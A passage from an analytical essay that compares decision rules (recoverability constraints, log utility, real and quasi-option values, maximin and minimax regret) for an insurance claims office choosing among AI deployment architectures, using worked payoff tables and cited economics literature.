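With reserves of 160 million, the office would prefer no AI to A, since a fault would leave it with only 10 million. With 10 billion it would prefer A, and its preference changes at about 3.4 billion. These answers don't require a separate rule about recovery. The constraint also has a weakness, because a fixed limit of 30 million would rule out A even for the office with 10 billion. An institution should set its tolerance in proportion to what it can afford to lose.

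However, the office with 160 million still has to estimate the probability of a fault. The curve has lowered the break-even point from 10.3% to about 2.7%, and the office prefers A to B only if the probability is below that. If its reserves were exactly 150 million, a fault would leave it with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the office would reject A at any probability above zero, just as it would under the constraint.

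Whether the curve should be logarithmic is a separate dispute. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of an older paper, accepts that someone who maximises growth will almost certainly end up richer after a long sequence of bets, but denies that this makes the strategy best. For utility functions of the form *x*^γ/γ, with γ not equal to zero, the strategy is suboptimal over any number of periods and never becomes a good approximation to the best one. Another reprint, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), accepts that the growth maximiser will very probably beat Samuelson himself, who is acting on a different taste for risk.

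Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, works out the difference for an investor dividing money between a safe and a risky asset. The share to put in the risky one is

θ = (μ − *r*) / (γσ²)

where μ − *r* is the expected return above the safe rate, σ is the volatility and γ is now the investor's relative risk aversion. The growth rule gives the same answer only when γ is 1. Take an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%. The growth rule would put 150% of the investor's wealth in the risky asset, which means borrowing. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 would put in 50%.

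Maximising growth can therefore still lead to heavy losses. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the policy for many uses but also reports how badly it can go. In 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, 166 runs ended with more than 100 times the starting wealth, but the worst run turned 1,000 into 18. Halving the bets raised the worst result to 145, but only one run then ended with more than 100 times the starting wealth. An institution that could not survive such a fall needs to limit its losses as well as pursue growth.

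The growth rule can also give too much weight to rare disasters. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) imagine someone with $10,000 facing two processes over three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round and leaves a small fraction of a cent. The second has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying wealth by ten, and otherwise destroys practically all of it. The second leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, but its possible loss is so extreme that the first has the higher average growth rate. Strict ranking by the worst outcome would also select the first. The recoverability constraint would at least reject both, because the first is certain to cause an unrecoverable loss and the second could cause one.

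Doctor and colleagues also argue that expected utility requires no assumption about ergodicity, because it can apply to a choice made only once. Peters and Adamou answer that the way wealth changes gives a reason to choose a particular utility function, linear if gains and losses add up and logarithmic if they multiply. They regard this as a testable prediction about behaviour. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) found experimentally that people became more risk-averse when gambles multiplied their wealth than when they added to it. Doctor and colleagues object that the multiplying gambles were also harder to assess, which could explain the caution. Even if both kinds of gamble were equally easy to assess, evidence of how people choose would not establish how an institution should choose.

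For the claims office, the useful question in this debate is whether its losses compound. If they do, single-period averages are misleading, and either a curved utility function or a loss limit would correct for that. The utility function gives more precise answers when the probability estimates are reliable, but the loss limit is easier to apply and to explain to a board when they aren't.

### When caution rules out everything

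Strict ranking leads the claims office to choose D because an office without an AI system can't have one fail. The recovery scores for the first failure on the office's list also favor D, by 100% to C's 98%, so the office would give up 13 million of expected value to gain two percentage points. An institution that always ranked this way would almost never adopt anything new.

A strict ranking could sort architectures into broad classes of recoverability instead of by exact scores, so that small differences no longer mattered. With only two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, the ranking becomes a constraint that excludes the unacceptable architectures. Strict ranking by exact scores is therefore hard to defend, and the reasonable versions of strict ranking are close to that constraint.

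The constraint can have a similar problem. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong rule against taking risks gives no direction, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. People fail to notice this when they look at only some of the risks. One reason is loss aversion, which makes a loss from the present position seem worse than missing an equal gain.

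The claims office's payoff table omits the costs of not adopting AI. It measures every architecture against carrying on without AI, so D scores zero in every state. Suppose an epidemic would keep half the staff at home for months and cost an office without AI 40 million. D would then fail an absolute loss limit of 30 million, while B might pass because the agents could keep working. To test D fairly, the office would have to measure every architecture's worst case in absolute terms, including the costs of not adopting AI.

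If every architecture failed the test, the office would need a second step, such as choosing the one whose worst loss exceeds the limit by the least and then trying to improve it. The office should decide on this step in advance. Otherwise, managers could treat the lack of a passing option as permission to ignore the test.

Taleb and colleagues reject the charge that precaution leads to paralysis, because they limit it to ruin that spreads. Crossing a road is dangerous, but one person's accident does not kill everyone else, and others can learn from it. They think progress has come through contained failures. This suggests the office could apply the constraint by trying A's agents on one type of claim, with losses it could absorb, while keeping the old process for the rest.

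People can still disagree about which harms would spread. Taleb and colleagues place genetically modified crops in the forbidden class. The Parrott Lab, a plant science group at the University of Georgia, replies that their scenario of a single crop taking over the world's food supply ignores biological realities. A formal argument about ruin cannot show whether a particular failure could happen, so for AI, the institution needs people who understand both the technology and the work to judge what belongs on its list.

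The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* raises the open question of how plausible a threat must be before it justifies precaution. The claims office could leave out any failure it thinks less likely than, say, one in 1,000. This would exclude far-fetched scenarios, and the office would only need to judge whether each failure is above or below that threshold. But the rule's main advantage was that it needed few probabilities, and a threshold brings them back. The office could also badly misjudge the likelihood of a failure that has never happened.

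### The tolerance is a judgement

A small change in the tolerance can change which option the constraint selects. Lowering it from 21 million to 19 million moves the office from B to C and costs it 16.5 million of expected value, yet no one could justify a tolerance to within 2 million by argument alone. An office this close to the threshold should first check whether it could cheaply reduce B's worst loss.

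Expected value also relies on judgements about probabilities and the curve of the utility function, but a board can discuss the tolerance in more familiar terms, such as how much of its reserves it would spend and how long customers would wait. As with the list of failures, the board should settle the tolerance before anyone compares architectures, and nobody who would gain from a particular architecture should set it.

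The penalty avoids the sharp cutoff, since a loss of 31 million counts only slightly more against the architecture than a loss of 30 million. But the office has to choose λ, which is harder to relate to anything the board knows. The office could use both, with the constraint for losses that would close it and the penalty for smaller losses that still exceed its normal budget.

### When the institution recovers and the people do not

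An institution can recover years before the people it harmed, as happened in Michigan. The amounts in the payoff table do not capture this. If a wrongly refused claimant gives up, the office may even appear to have saved money.

A separate time limit for claimants would help, but its effect depends on when it starts. The office's 90-day limit runs from the discovery of the fault. In the worked case the fault is discovered after a year, so some claimants would already have waited that long before recovery began. If the limit for claimants were 30 days from the wrongful refusal, B would fail however fast the office could switch suppliers. B would pass only if the office prevented wrongful refusals or found them sooner. For example, the agents could approve claims on their own but send every proposed refusal to a member of staff. Most of the agents' unsupervised mistakes would then cost the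 office money instead of leaving a claimant without it.

The best reason to doubt a rule based only on whether the institution can recover is that it could pass every test by shifting its losses onto outsiders. The rule can include outsiders' losses, but only if the institution chooses to count them or a regulator requires it.

### Proposals that make irreversibility the test

*Avoiding the iron cage of AI technocracy* (2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, proposes a *forgiveness factor* for digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which other services depend. The principle starts from the people affected, who often cannot opt out of these systems and can be denied critical services because of a mistake. Anyone deciding whether to integrate AI should consider what harm it might cause and whether that harm is reversible, and should link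 the answer to safeguards, audits and ways of challenging decisions. The paper also proposes an oversight agency whose members would agree to common standards. The forgiveness factor is a principle for evaluating a decision, so an office using it would still have to choose its own limits on harm and delay.

Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, offers a more detailed scheme for regulators, the *Systemic Irreversibility Baseline*. It counts a harm as effectively irreversible if nobody can restore what was lost to functional equivalence within a period that matters for governance. The scheme then assigns harms to four kinds of response:

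- **Restorable harm from a product:** the usual remedies after the event.
- **Irreversible but local harm from a product:** strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove fault.
- **Irreversible harm across a system:** precautions built into the technology in advance.
- **Job losses from AI that works as intended:** economic policy to help with the transition.

In the claims office, a late payment that could be remedied by paying interest would fall under the first response, and a family losing its home would fall under the second. The staff who lost their jobs under A would fall under the fourth even if the agents never made a mistake. For harm across a system, Duseja specifies four design requirements: traceable human oversight, auditable thresholds for uncertainty, deliberate friction in user interfaces, and records of where content came from.

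Duseja developed the baseline, published as a preprint, by comparing existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. It is the most useful of these proposals for deciding which kind of law should apply. An institution still needs its own test, because society can recover from a harm that is large enough to close the institution that caused it.

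*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes hard boundaries for AI systems: no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or capital accounts, and no power to expand their own permissions faster than a low, externally reviewed rate. This applies the constraint form of the rule to authority instead of losses. Part of the reasoning is that small error rates add up. If each settled claim had a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, an office that settled 50,000 claims a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one such loss that year.

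Shu and Wei present a theorem that these boundaries keep ultimate control with human institutions, but the proof gives little support beyond its assumptions. They argue that each boundary caps part of an AI system's power, but do not show that the total must be lower than a human institution's. Expansion at a small permitted rate could also become large over time. They acknowledge that the model still needs calibration in particular sectors. They define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal but do not say how large, so the claims office could not tell from the definition whether a refused claim qualifies.

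*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) treats irreversibility as one of five characteristics that identify tasks people should lead, with AI supporting them. An action is *consequentially irreversible* if its legal, financial, reputational or institutional effects spread through human systems and nobody can undo them. Li's examples include a judge publishing a sentence and a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. The other characteristics include the need for a particular person to bear responsibility, and Li expects the tasks most resistant to automation to have at least three of the five. The paper is conceptual and offers no scale for measuring the characteristics.

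Irreversibility alone is also a weak reason to prefer a human decision maker, because a person's mistake can be just as permanent. Irreversibility supports extra checks, delays and chances to appeal, whether a person or an AI decides. If the claims office's staff wrongly refuse more claims than the agents do, letting only staff refuse claims would cause more families to lose their homes before anyone corrects the mistake.

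## The case for expected value with the option to reverse priced in

An institution can value the ability to recover from a failure without making a separate rule about it. On this view, recoverability matters only because it changes the payoffs, so the institution should estimate what it is worth, include that in the expected value of each architecture, and choose the architecture with the highest total. Unlike the constraint, this approach lets the institution weigh an unrecoverable loss, even ruin, against other losses.

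### What B's exit is worth

The second supplier and the old process will be of little use to the claims office unless staff keep them ready, for example by settling some claims by hand and rehearsing the transfer of data. Suppose this upkeep costs 3 million over the planning period whether or not a fault appears, and reduces the loss by 100 million if one does. B's payoffs of +35 and −20 million already include it. If the office neglected its backup, they would be +38 and −117 million. If *p* is again the probability of a fault, then, in millions:

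value of the exit = 100*p* − 3

The exit is worth 7 million at a probability of 10% and breaks even at 3%. To decide on the upkeep, the office therefore only has to judge whether the probability is above 3%.

The earlier break-even point of 10.3% was for B's whole backup compared with A. At 5%, A is still worth the most. Paying for a backup and then letting it decay is worth the least, 2 million less than B with its upkeep.

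Pricing and the constraint differ most when a fault is very unlikely. With a tolerance of 30 million, an office that follows the constraint and keeps B must pay for the upkeep however unlikely a fault is, because a fault would otherwise cost it 117 million. At a probability of one in 1,000, it would spend 3 million to avoid an expected loss of 0.1 million. Someone who favours pricing would call this waste, while a defender of the constraint would again doubt that anyone could know the probability was so low.

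A working exit can also justify handing over more work to AI. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) found in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that the option to disinvest generally raises a firm's incentive to invest, while the option to expand later lowers it. The claims office is an example of the first effect. B is better than C up to a fault probability of about 57% if the exit works, but only up to about 17% if the backup has been neglected.

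### From land to business investment

The idea of putting a value on the ability to wait comes from the same environmental research as the irreversibility constraint, including two 1974 papers, Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* and one by Arrow and Fisher.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises a result about all-or-nothing choices and choices with linear benefits, where each further unit adds the same amount. If the future benefits are uncertain, the investment is irreversible and the decision maker can expect to learn more, there is a reason to delay that a plain comparison of expected values misses. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even to an institution that cares only about the average payoff.

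Other economists applied the same reasoning to business. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) notes that firms can delay most investment spending but cannot get the money back once it is spent.

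Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought the approach to a wide audience. It compares an opportunity to invest to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A firm that invests irreversibly gives up its option to wait, so Dixit and Pindyck count the lost value of that option as part of the cost of investing. Economists call such options on projects and equipment *real options*.

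### When to commit and when to wait

Traeger shows how these ideas change the usual rule, under which a decision maker goes ahead whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. The derivation compares four expected values:

- **V(commit)** is the value of committing now, which leaves nothing to decide later.
- **V(never)** is the value of holding back now and for good.
- **V(later)** is the value of holding back with the option to commit later, but without learning anything in the meantime.
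- **V(learn)** is the value of holding back, learning how things stand and then deciding.

The differences between them have names:

net present value = V(commit) − V(never)

simple option value = V(later) − V(never)

quasi-option value = V(learn) − V(later)

The net present value compares acting now with never acting. The simple option value is the value of being able to act later even if no new information arrives, and the quasi-option value is the extra value that comes from new information.

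A decision maker who expects to learn should commit now only if

V(commit) > V(learn)

Subtracting V(never) from both sides gives

V(commit) − V(never) > V(learn) − V(never)

The left side is the net present value. The right side can be split by subtracting V(later) and adding it back:

V(learn) − V(never) = [V(learn) − V(later)] + [V(later) − V(never)]

The rule is therefore to commit now only if

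net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

Traeger illustrates the rule with a project that costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with even odds. Its net present value is 2 − 1 = 1, so under the usual rule the decision maker should go ahead. Now suppose the decision maker can wait one period, which reduces all values by a tenth. If they learn nothing while waiting, the delayed project is worth 0.9. If they learn what the payoff will be, they invest only when it is 4, so waiting is worth 0.9 × ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.35, more than the 1 from investing immediately.

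Committing could be right if delay lost more of the value. The two options break even when delay loses a third of it, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1.

The claims office could also start with B and drop the backup after a good first year. Its payoff table leaves this option out, but the same method can be used to calculate the expected value. Suppose the planning period lasts three years, the backup costs 5 million a year, and any serious fault appears at the end of the first year. If no fault appears, the office drops the backup and ends up with 45 million. If one does, the office still has its backup and loses 20 million. The expected value is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × (−20) = 38.5 million.

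| | Traeger's project | Claims office (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| V(commit) | 1 | 30 (choose A now) |
| V(never) | 0 | 29.5 (keep B throughout) |
| V(later) | 0.9 | 29.5 |
| V(learn) | 1.35 | 38.5 |
| Net present value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Simple option value | 0.9 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.45 | 9 |

The office's simple option value is zero because dropping the backup without checking for a fault would be worse than keeping it. Dropping it unchecked would have an expected value of only 25 million, since a fault would cost 155 million, which is A's loss plus the first year's backup. The entire gain therefore comes from learning whether there is a fault. The quasi-option value of 9 million exceeds the net present value of 0.5 million, so the office should start with B. Starting with A is better only if the probability of a fault is below about 3.7%.

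Dixit and Pindyck's measure gives the same decision but a different number. It is the value of the best plan when the decision maker can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. Waiting is better whenever the measure is above zero. It is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35 for Traeger's project and 38.5 − 30 = 8.5 million for the claims office. Traeger considers this measure the simpler decision rule, while the quasi-option and simple option values show more clearly where the benefit of waiting comes from.

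All of these values depend on how much the office would learn. If only half of serious faults surfaced in the first year, the quasi-option value would fall from 9 million to 2.25 million. If fewer than a third did, it would be zero, because a first year with no serious faults would be too little evidence to justify dropping the backup. The constraint is stricter, because an office following it would have to keep the backup however good the first year had been, unless it took the fault off its list.

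There is little evidence on the size of quasi-option value outside such examples. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect when they surveyed people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To give up a year of learning, respondents implicitly wanted compensation worth more than 75% of their average willingness to pay, although the sample had only 158 people. An institution has to calculate its own figure instead of taking a typical one from such studies.

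Pricing in the option to reverse does not always favour delay. The OECD points out that a government that postpones action on global warming avoids spending money it may not be able to recover, but lets damage build up that may also be irreversible. An expected-value calculation should include both, while a constraint against irreversible failures has no equally simple way to weigh one irreversible loss against another.

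### Deploying, piloting or waiting

The claims office gains from learning whether its system is sound. An institution may also wait to avoid committing to a system that better AI will soon make outdated. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI and business software, chose the paper's numbers for illustration. The paper is useful for its algebra, which anyone can check.

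There are two periods. In each, a firm that has deployed AI earns

scale × capability × frontier

Scale is the economic importance of the task. Capability is the firm's ability to use AI, including its data, its staff's skills and its ways of checking the output. The frontier is how good and cheap the available AI is.

A firm that deploys now pays a cost it cannot recover and starts earning at once. Its system is built around today's models, so it captures only a share ρ of later improvements in AI. A firm that waits sees how far AI has advanced and then deploys only if that is profitable. A firm that runs a pilot also waits, but it pays a small cost to raise its own capability first.

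Suppose the current frontier, the firm's capability, the scale and the discount factor (the weight on second-period payoffs) are all 1. The future frontier will be 1 or 3 with even odds, so it averages 2. Deployment costs 1.5, and the firm learns nothing from it.

- **Deploy:** 1 − 1.5 + [1 + ρ × (2 − 1)] = 0.5 + ρ
- **Wait:** ½ × 0 + ½ × (3 − 1.5) = 0.75
- **Pilot costing 0.1 that adds 0.2 to capability:** ½ × 0 + ½ × (1.2 × 3 − 1.5) − 0.1 = 0.95

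The zeros occur because a firm that has held back will not deploy if the frontier stays at 1. Deploying now is better than waiting only if the system captures more than 25% of later progress, and better than the pilot only if the system captures more than 45%. The pilot is better than waiting as long as it costs less than 0.3.

Changing the forecast shows two further results:

| Future frontier | Deploy | Wait | Pilot | Share needed to beat waiting | Share needed to beat the pilot |
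|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 for certain | 0.5 + ρ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 or 3 | 0.5 + ρ | 0.75 | 0.95 | 25% | 45% |
| 2 or 4 | 0.5 + 2ρ | 1.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same average, so the value of deploying does not change between them. Uncertainty raises the value of waiting and piloting because a firm that has held back can skip deployment if progress disappoints. In the third row, AI improves by one unit more in either case, which makes all three choices more valuable but deploying now harder to justify. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". It does not hold for all numbers, and in some of Tewari's examples faster progress lowers the required share before raising it.

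A firm can raise ρ by making its AI models and suppliers easy to replace, but the expected-value model assumes this costs nothing. In the main example, raising ρ from 20% to 50% increases the value of deploying from 0.7 to 1.0. The firm should pay no more than 0.05 for that improvement, because at 20% it would have chosen the pilot, worth 0.95.

The result also depends on the assumption that the firm learns only from the pilot. If deploying added the same 0.2 to capability, it would beat the pilot at a share of about 21% instead of 45%.

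Tewari's model leaves out harm, which is its most important omission for an institution worried about its worst case. A system in the model can become outdated, but it always earns something, and the firm can lose no more than it spent. The model includes no loss like the claims office's 150 million, so it is better suited to choosing when to deploy than to choosing how much protection to keep.

The office can use the model to judge a pilot. The pilot's benefit is whatever the office could still use after changing AI models, such as knowledge of which claims need human judgement or a way to measure the quality of a decision. An impressive demonstration that depends on one supplier's current product would add little.

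### When expected learning does not favour caution

In all of these examples, the prospect of learning makes holding back more attractive. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that this holds for any all-or-nothing choice in which one option is irreversible. Better information helps only a decision maker who can still act on it, so the prospect of more information is never a reason to commit. Epstein gets a similar result for a planner who can pave any share of a piece of farmland. The more the planner expects to learn before the next decision, the less land they should pave now.

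The result can fail when the first decision affects later welfare directly as well as limiting later choices. In another of Epstein's examples, a person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods and will learn something about future returns before the second decision. Because money already spent is gone, the person has a reason to save more now and use the information later. But better information also lets them manage their savings better and gives them less reason to worry about the future, so they may spend more now.

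In this model, relative risk aversion determines which effect is stronger. It measures how steeply the value of extra money falls as wealth rises. The prospect of learning leads the person to save more if relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1, which is logarithmic utility.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find a similar condition for a product that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much people have consumed in total, and scientists will learn more about it over time. People who expect this should cut their consumption now only if

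prudence > 2 × risk aversion

If *v* is the utility function, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. Prudence measures how much more someone saves when their future becomes riskier. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then at consumption *x* risk aversion is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*. The condition that prudence exceeds twice risk aversion then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, so the condition may well fail.

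In their simulations with γ at 0.5, moving from no expected learning to the highest level tested cut initial consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people also could not remove any of the toxic stock later. With γ at 2, expected learning raised initial consumption if people could freely remove the stock. If they could not, the two effects opposed each other, and a little more learning could either raise or lower consumption.

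Narain and colleagues reply that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than this suggests, because the conditions in the earlier papers are sufficient but not necessary.

They also dispute one of Epstein's counterexamples, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy more machinery, which looks less cautious. But if workers cannot easily replace machines, buying more machinery is the flexible choice, because it gives the firm a wider range of output to choose from later.

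Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in the savings example, but they regard this as a special case, which they attribute to people strongly preferring steady consumption from one period to the next. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the effect will hold if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

If the claims office is deciding whether to give up the old process for good, its choice is close to all-or-nothing, so Epstein's simple result applies and the prospect of learning favours B.

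Deciding how many types of claim to automate this year is more like the toxic product case, because wrongful refusals accumulate and affect the office later. An office that expects much better audits next year could reasonably automate more now, since it could correct its course sooner. Waiting because an institution will soon know more is therefore sound for some decisions about AI and unreliable for others, so the office has to work out the payoffs in each case.

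### Options that organisations fail to use

An exit has value only if the institution uses it when it should. Suppose *q* is the chance that the claims office would use its exit in time after a fault. At a fault probability of 10%, the exit is worth 10*q* − 3 million. That is 7 million if the office is certain to use it and 2 million if *q* is 50%. If *q* is below 30%, the upkeep costs more than the exit saves. With *q* at 50%, B as a whole would be worth 24.5 million, well below A's 30 million.

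*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that organisations often overestimate *q*. The holder of a financial option can see its market price, cannot influence the value of the underlying asset and has to decide by a fixed date. A manager running a project usually has no such price or date, and can always try to improve the project.

A failed test shows only that the project did not work in that form, with that budget and by that time. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Institutions that use AI are especially exposed to it, because it is always possible that the supplier's next model will solve the problem.

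Adner and Levinthal also note that executives with many projects can drop one fairly easily, but the managers who run it may lose standing or even their careers. Those managers also see their own project's potential more clearly than they see the alternatives. Managers at one technology firm described a group of projects as on "death row" because the firm had formally recognised that it should end them but kept reprieving them.

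The claims office can stay too long without making a mistake. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes "rational escalation" when there are sunk costs. Once the office has paid to fit the agents to its work, continuing costs less than starting again elsewhere. Each review may then be right to recommend staying, even if the office would never have agreed to the total cost at the start.

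Unclear evidence makes the timing even harder. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* models managers who receive noisy signals about how an investment is doing. Under some conditions, greater uncertainty makes it better to commit to one path than to stay flexible, contrary to the standard result. A firm that ignores the noise can also lose substantially on an option it thought would limit its losses.

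Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set the conditions for abandoning a project before it begins, with deadlines, milestones and a narrow definition of what the project may attempt. They accept that a strict rule can end a project that has failed at its original purpose but turned out to suit a better one.

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that an organisation can change a project's scale or redirect it as well as abandon it. They add that conditions set at the start reflect only what the organisation knew then, so a good manager should revise them. They blame poor management, rather than the theory, when organisations fail to end bad projects. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal reply that this treats a strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation, because an organisation that wants efficient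 exits has to give up some freedom to explore.

Some evidence suggests that firms do act as the theory recommends. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined Canadian copper mines' decisions to invest in capacity. Option theory explained the size and timing of the investments well, and the test rejected the simple net present value rule. But copper has a public market price, which gives managers the kind of clear outside signal that Adner and Levinthal consider necessary. The test was also about when to invest, and a firm that does this well may still be bad at abandoning investments.

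Adner and Levinthal have the stronger argument about exiting a failing AI system. Redirecting a project is useful when the aim is to discover something, but the claims office is paying for its exit to limit a loss. Missing a few discoveries is acceptable if the office stops using the system on time.

Before deployment, the office could commit to returning to the old process if reviewers overturn more than a set share of the agents' refusals in any month. It could give the decision to someone whose career does not depend on the agents, and require that person to explain in writing any choice to keep them. Without such a commitment, the office should not value its exit at the full 7 million.

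## The case for rules that need no probabilities

Estimating the value of an exit requires two probabilities, the chance of a fault and the chance that managers act in time. An institution that trusts neither number can choose from the payoffs alone. The statistician Abraham Wald studied one such rule, maximin, in a 1950 book. Reviewing the book a year later, Leonard Savage objected to the rule's pessimism and suggested minimax regret instead, according to Dominitz and Manski's *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

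Let *w*(*c*, *s*) be the payoff of choice *c* in state *s*. Maximin selects the choice with the best worst payoff:

max over *c* [ min over *s* *w*(*c*, *s*) ]

Minimax regret first measures how far each choice falls short of the best available choice *d* in the same state:

regret(*c*, *s*) = max over *d* *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

It then selects the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest:

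min over *c* [ max over *s* regret(*c*, *s*) ]

For the claims office, in millions:

| Architecture | Worst payoff | Regret if sound | Regret if faulty | Maximum regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. One supplier, old process gone | −150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| B. Second supplier, old process usable | −20 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| C. AI advises only | −5 | 35 | 5 | 35 |
| D. No adoption | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

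Maximin selects D and minimax regret selects B. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) suggests reading maximum regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation for wrong decisions. On this reading, an office that chose B would owe at most 20 million, measured against the choice it would have made had it known from the start whether the system was sound.

### What maximin ignores

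Maximin is the limit of expected utility as risk aversion grows without bound. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) points out that maximin can therefore let a trivial difference in one terrible state determine the whole choice.

Suppose the claims office measures its payoffs in absolute terms and would break even without AI in an ordinary year, so the payoffs above do not change. Suppose it also considers a third state, a ruinous storm season that costs it 199 million under A and 200 million under any other option. The worst payoff under A is now better than the worst payoff under any other option, so maximin selects A instead of D. This saves 1 million in a storm season, but a fault under A would still cost 150 million. Minimax regret still selects B, because no option has more than 1 million of regret in a storm season.

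Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The difference is small, and few real decisions resemble these random problems, so the storm example is the better reason to prefer minimax regret.

### When no estimate is credible

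Manski defends minimax regret for people who cannot credibly assign probabilities to the states. The argument starts from Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. If the claims office assumes a 10% chance of the fault, it gets a definite answer, but that answer is no more credible than the 10%. Minimax regret uses the list of states without probabilities. Unlike maximin, it also accounts for both possible mistakes, trusting a faulty system and rejecting a sound one.

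The office can use the same approach to work out how good an audit must be before it should act on the result. Manski has shown that when someone uses sample data to choose between two options, the regret in each state is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from that mistake. If the office is deciding only between A and B, always choosing B has a maximum regret of 15 million. If it instead chooses A whenever the system passes an audit, and the audit misses 20% of faults, its regret when there is a fault is 0.2 × 130 = 26 million. Acting on the audit gives a lower maximum regret only if the audit misses fewer than about 11.5% of faults.

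Manski also finds that minimax regret can favour splitting a population between two treatments when maximin would give everyone the same one. If the claims office could divide its claims between architectures, and the payoffs scaled with the share of claims, it would minimise its maximum regret by settling six-sevenths of them under B and one-seventh under C. That would reduce its maximum regret from 20 million to about 17.9 million.

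However, following a rule that needs no probabilities can still amount to assuming some. A minimax-regret plan often also maximises expected value under one particular set of probabilities, the *least favourable prior*. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, therefore propose asking whether it would be reasonable to act as if those probabilities were true. For the split between B and C, the chance of a fault under this prior is 57%. Maximin's choice of D maximises expected value only if the chance is at least 75%, and few offices that believed either figure would be considering AI.

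This check is less damaging for an office that must choose a single architecture, since B has the highest expected value at any probability between about 10% and 57%. Sometimes the check is impossible, as in a case Anderson and Zachary construct with three options and three scenarios, where no set of probabilities would give the minimax-regret option the lowest expected cost.

### Why regret and recoverability agree on B

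Minimax regret and the recoverability constraint both select B, but only because of the particular payoffs in this example. Suppose A would earn 200 million instead of 50 million if the system were sound, and nothing else changed.

| Architecture | Regret if sound | Regret if faulty | Maximum regret | Within a loss limit of 30 million? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0 | 150 | 150 | No |
| B | 165 | 20 | 165 | Yes |
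| C | 185 | 5 | 185 | Yes |
| D | 200 | 0 | 200 | Yes |

Minimax regret now selects A, while the constraint still rules it out. Minimax regret switches to A when A's payoff in the sound state exceeds 185 million.

The rules give different results because regret counts a forgone gain as a loss, so by that measure missing 165 million is worse than losing 150 million. The constraint counts only what the office would have to repair after a failure, so increasing A's potential gain cannot affect whether A passes. An office that lost 150 million might close, but one that missed the gain would still have its staff and reserves and could perhaps adopt A later.

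Which answer is right depends on the office. If the probability of a fault were 10%, A would have an expected value of 165 million and B 29.5 million, so the constraint would cost the office 135.5 million in expected value. An insurer that could easily absorb A's loss should set a higher limit. For an office that the loss would close, the greater mistake is to treat a missed gain as equivalent to closure.

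### An option that nobody would choose

Minimax regret has a stranger property. Suppose the original payoffs apply, with A at +50 million, and a supplier offers to automate the entire insurance company. This option, E, would earn 200 million if the system is sound and lose 2 billion if it is faulty. At a 10% probability of a fault, its expected value is −20 million.

| Architecture | Maximum regret without E | Maximum regret with E |
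|---|---:|---:|
| A | 150 | 150 |
| B | 20 | 165 |
| C | 35 | 185 |
| D | 50 | 200 |
| E | – | 2,000 |

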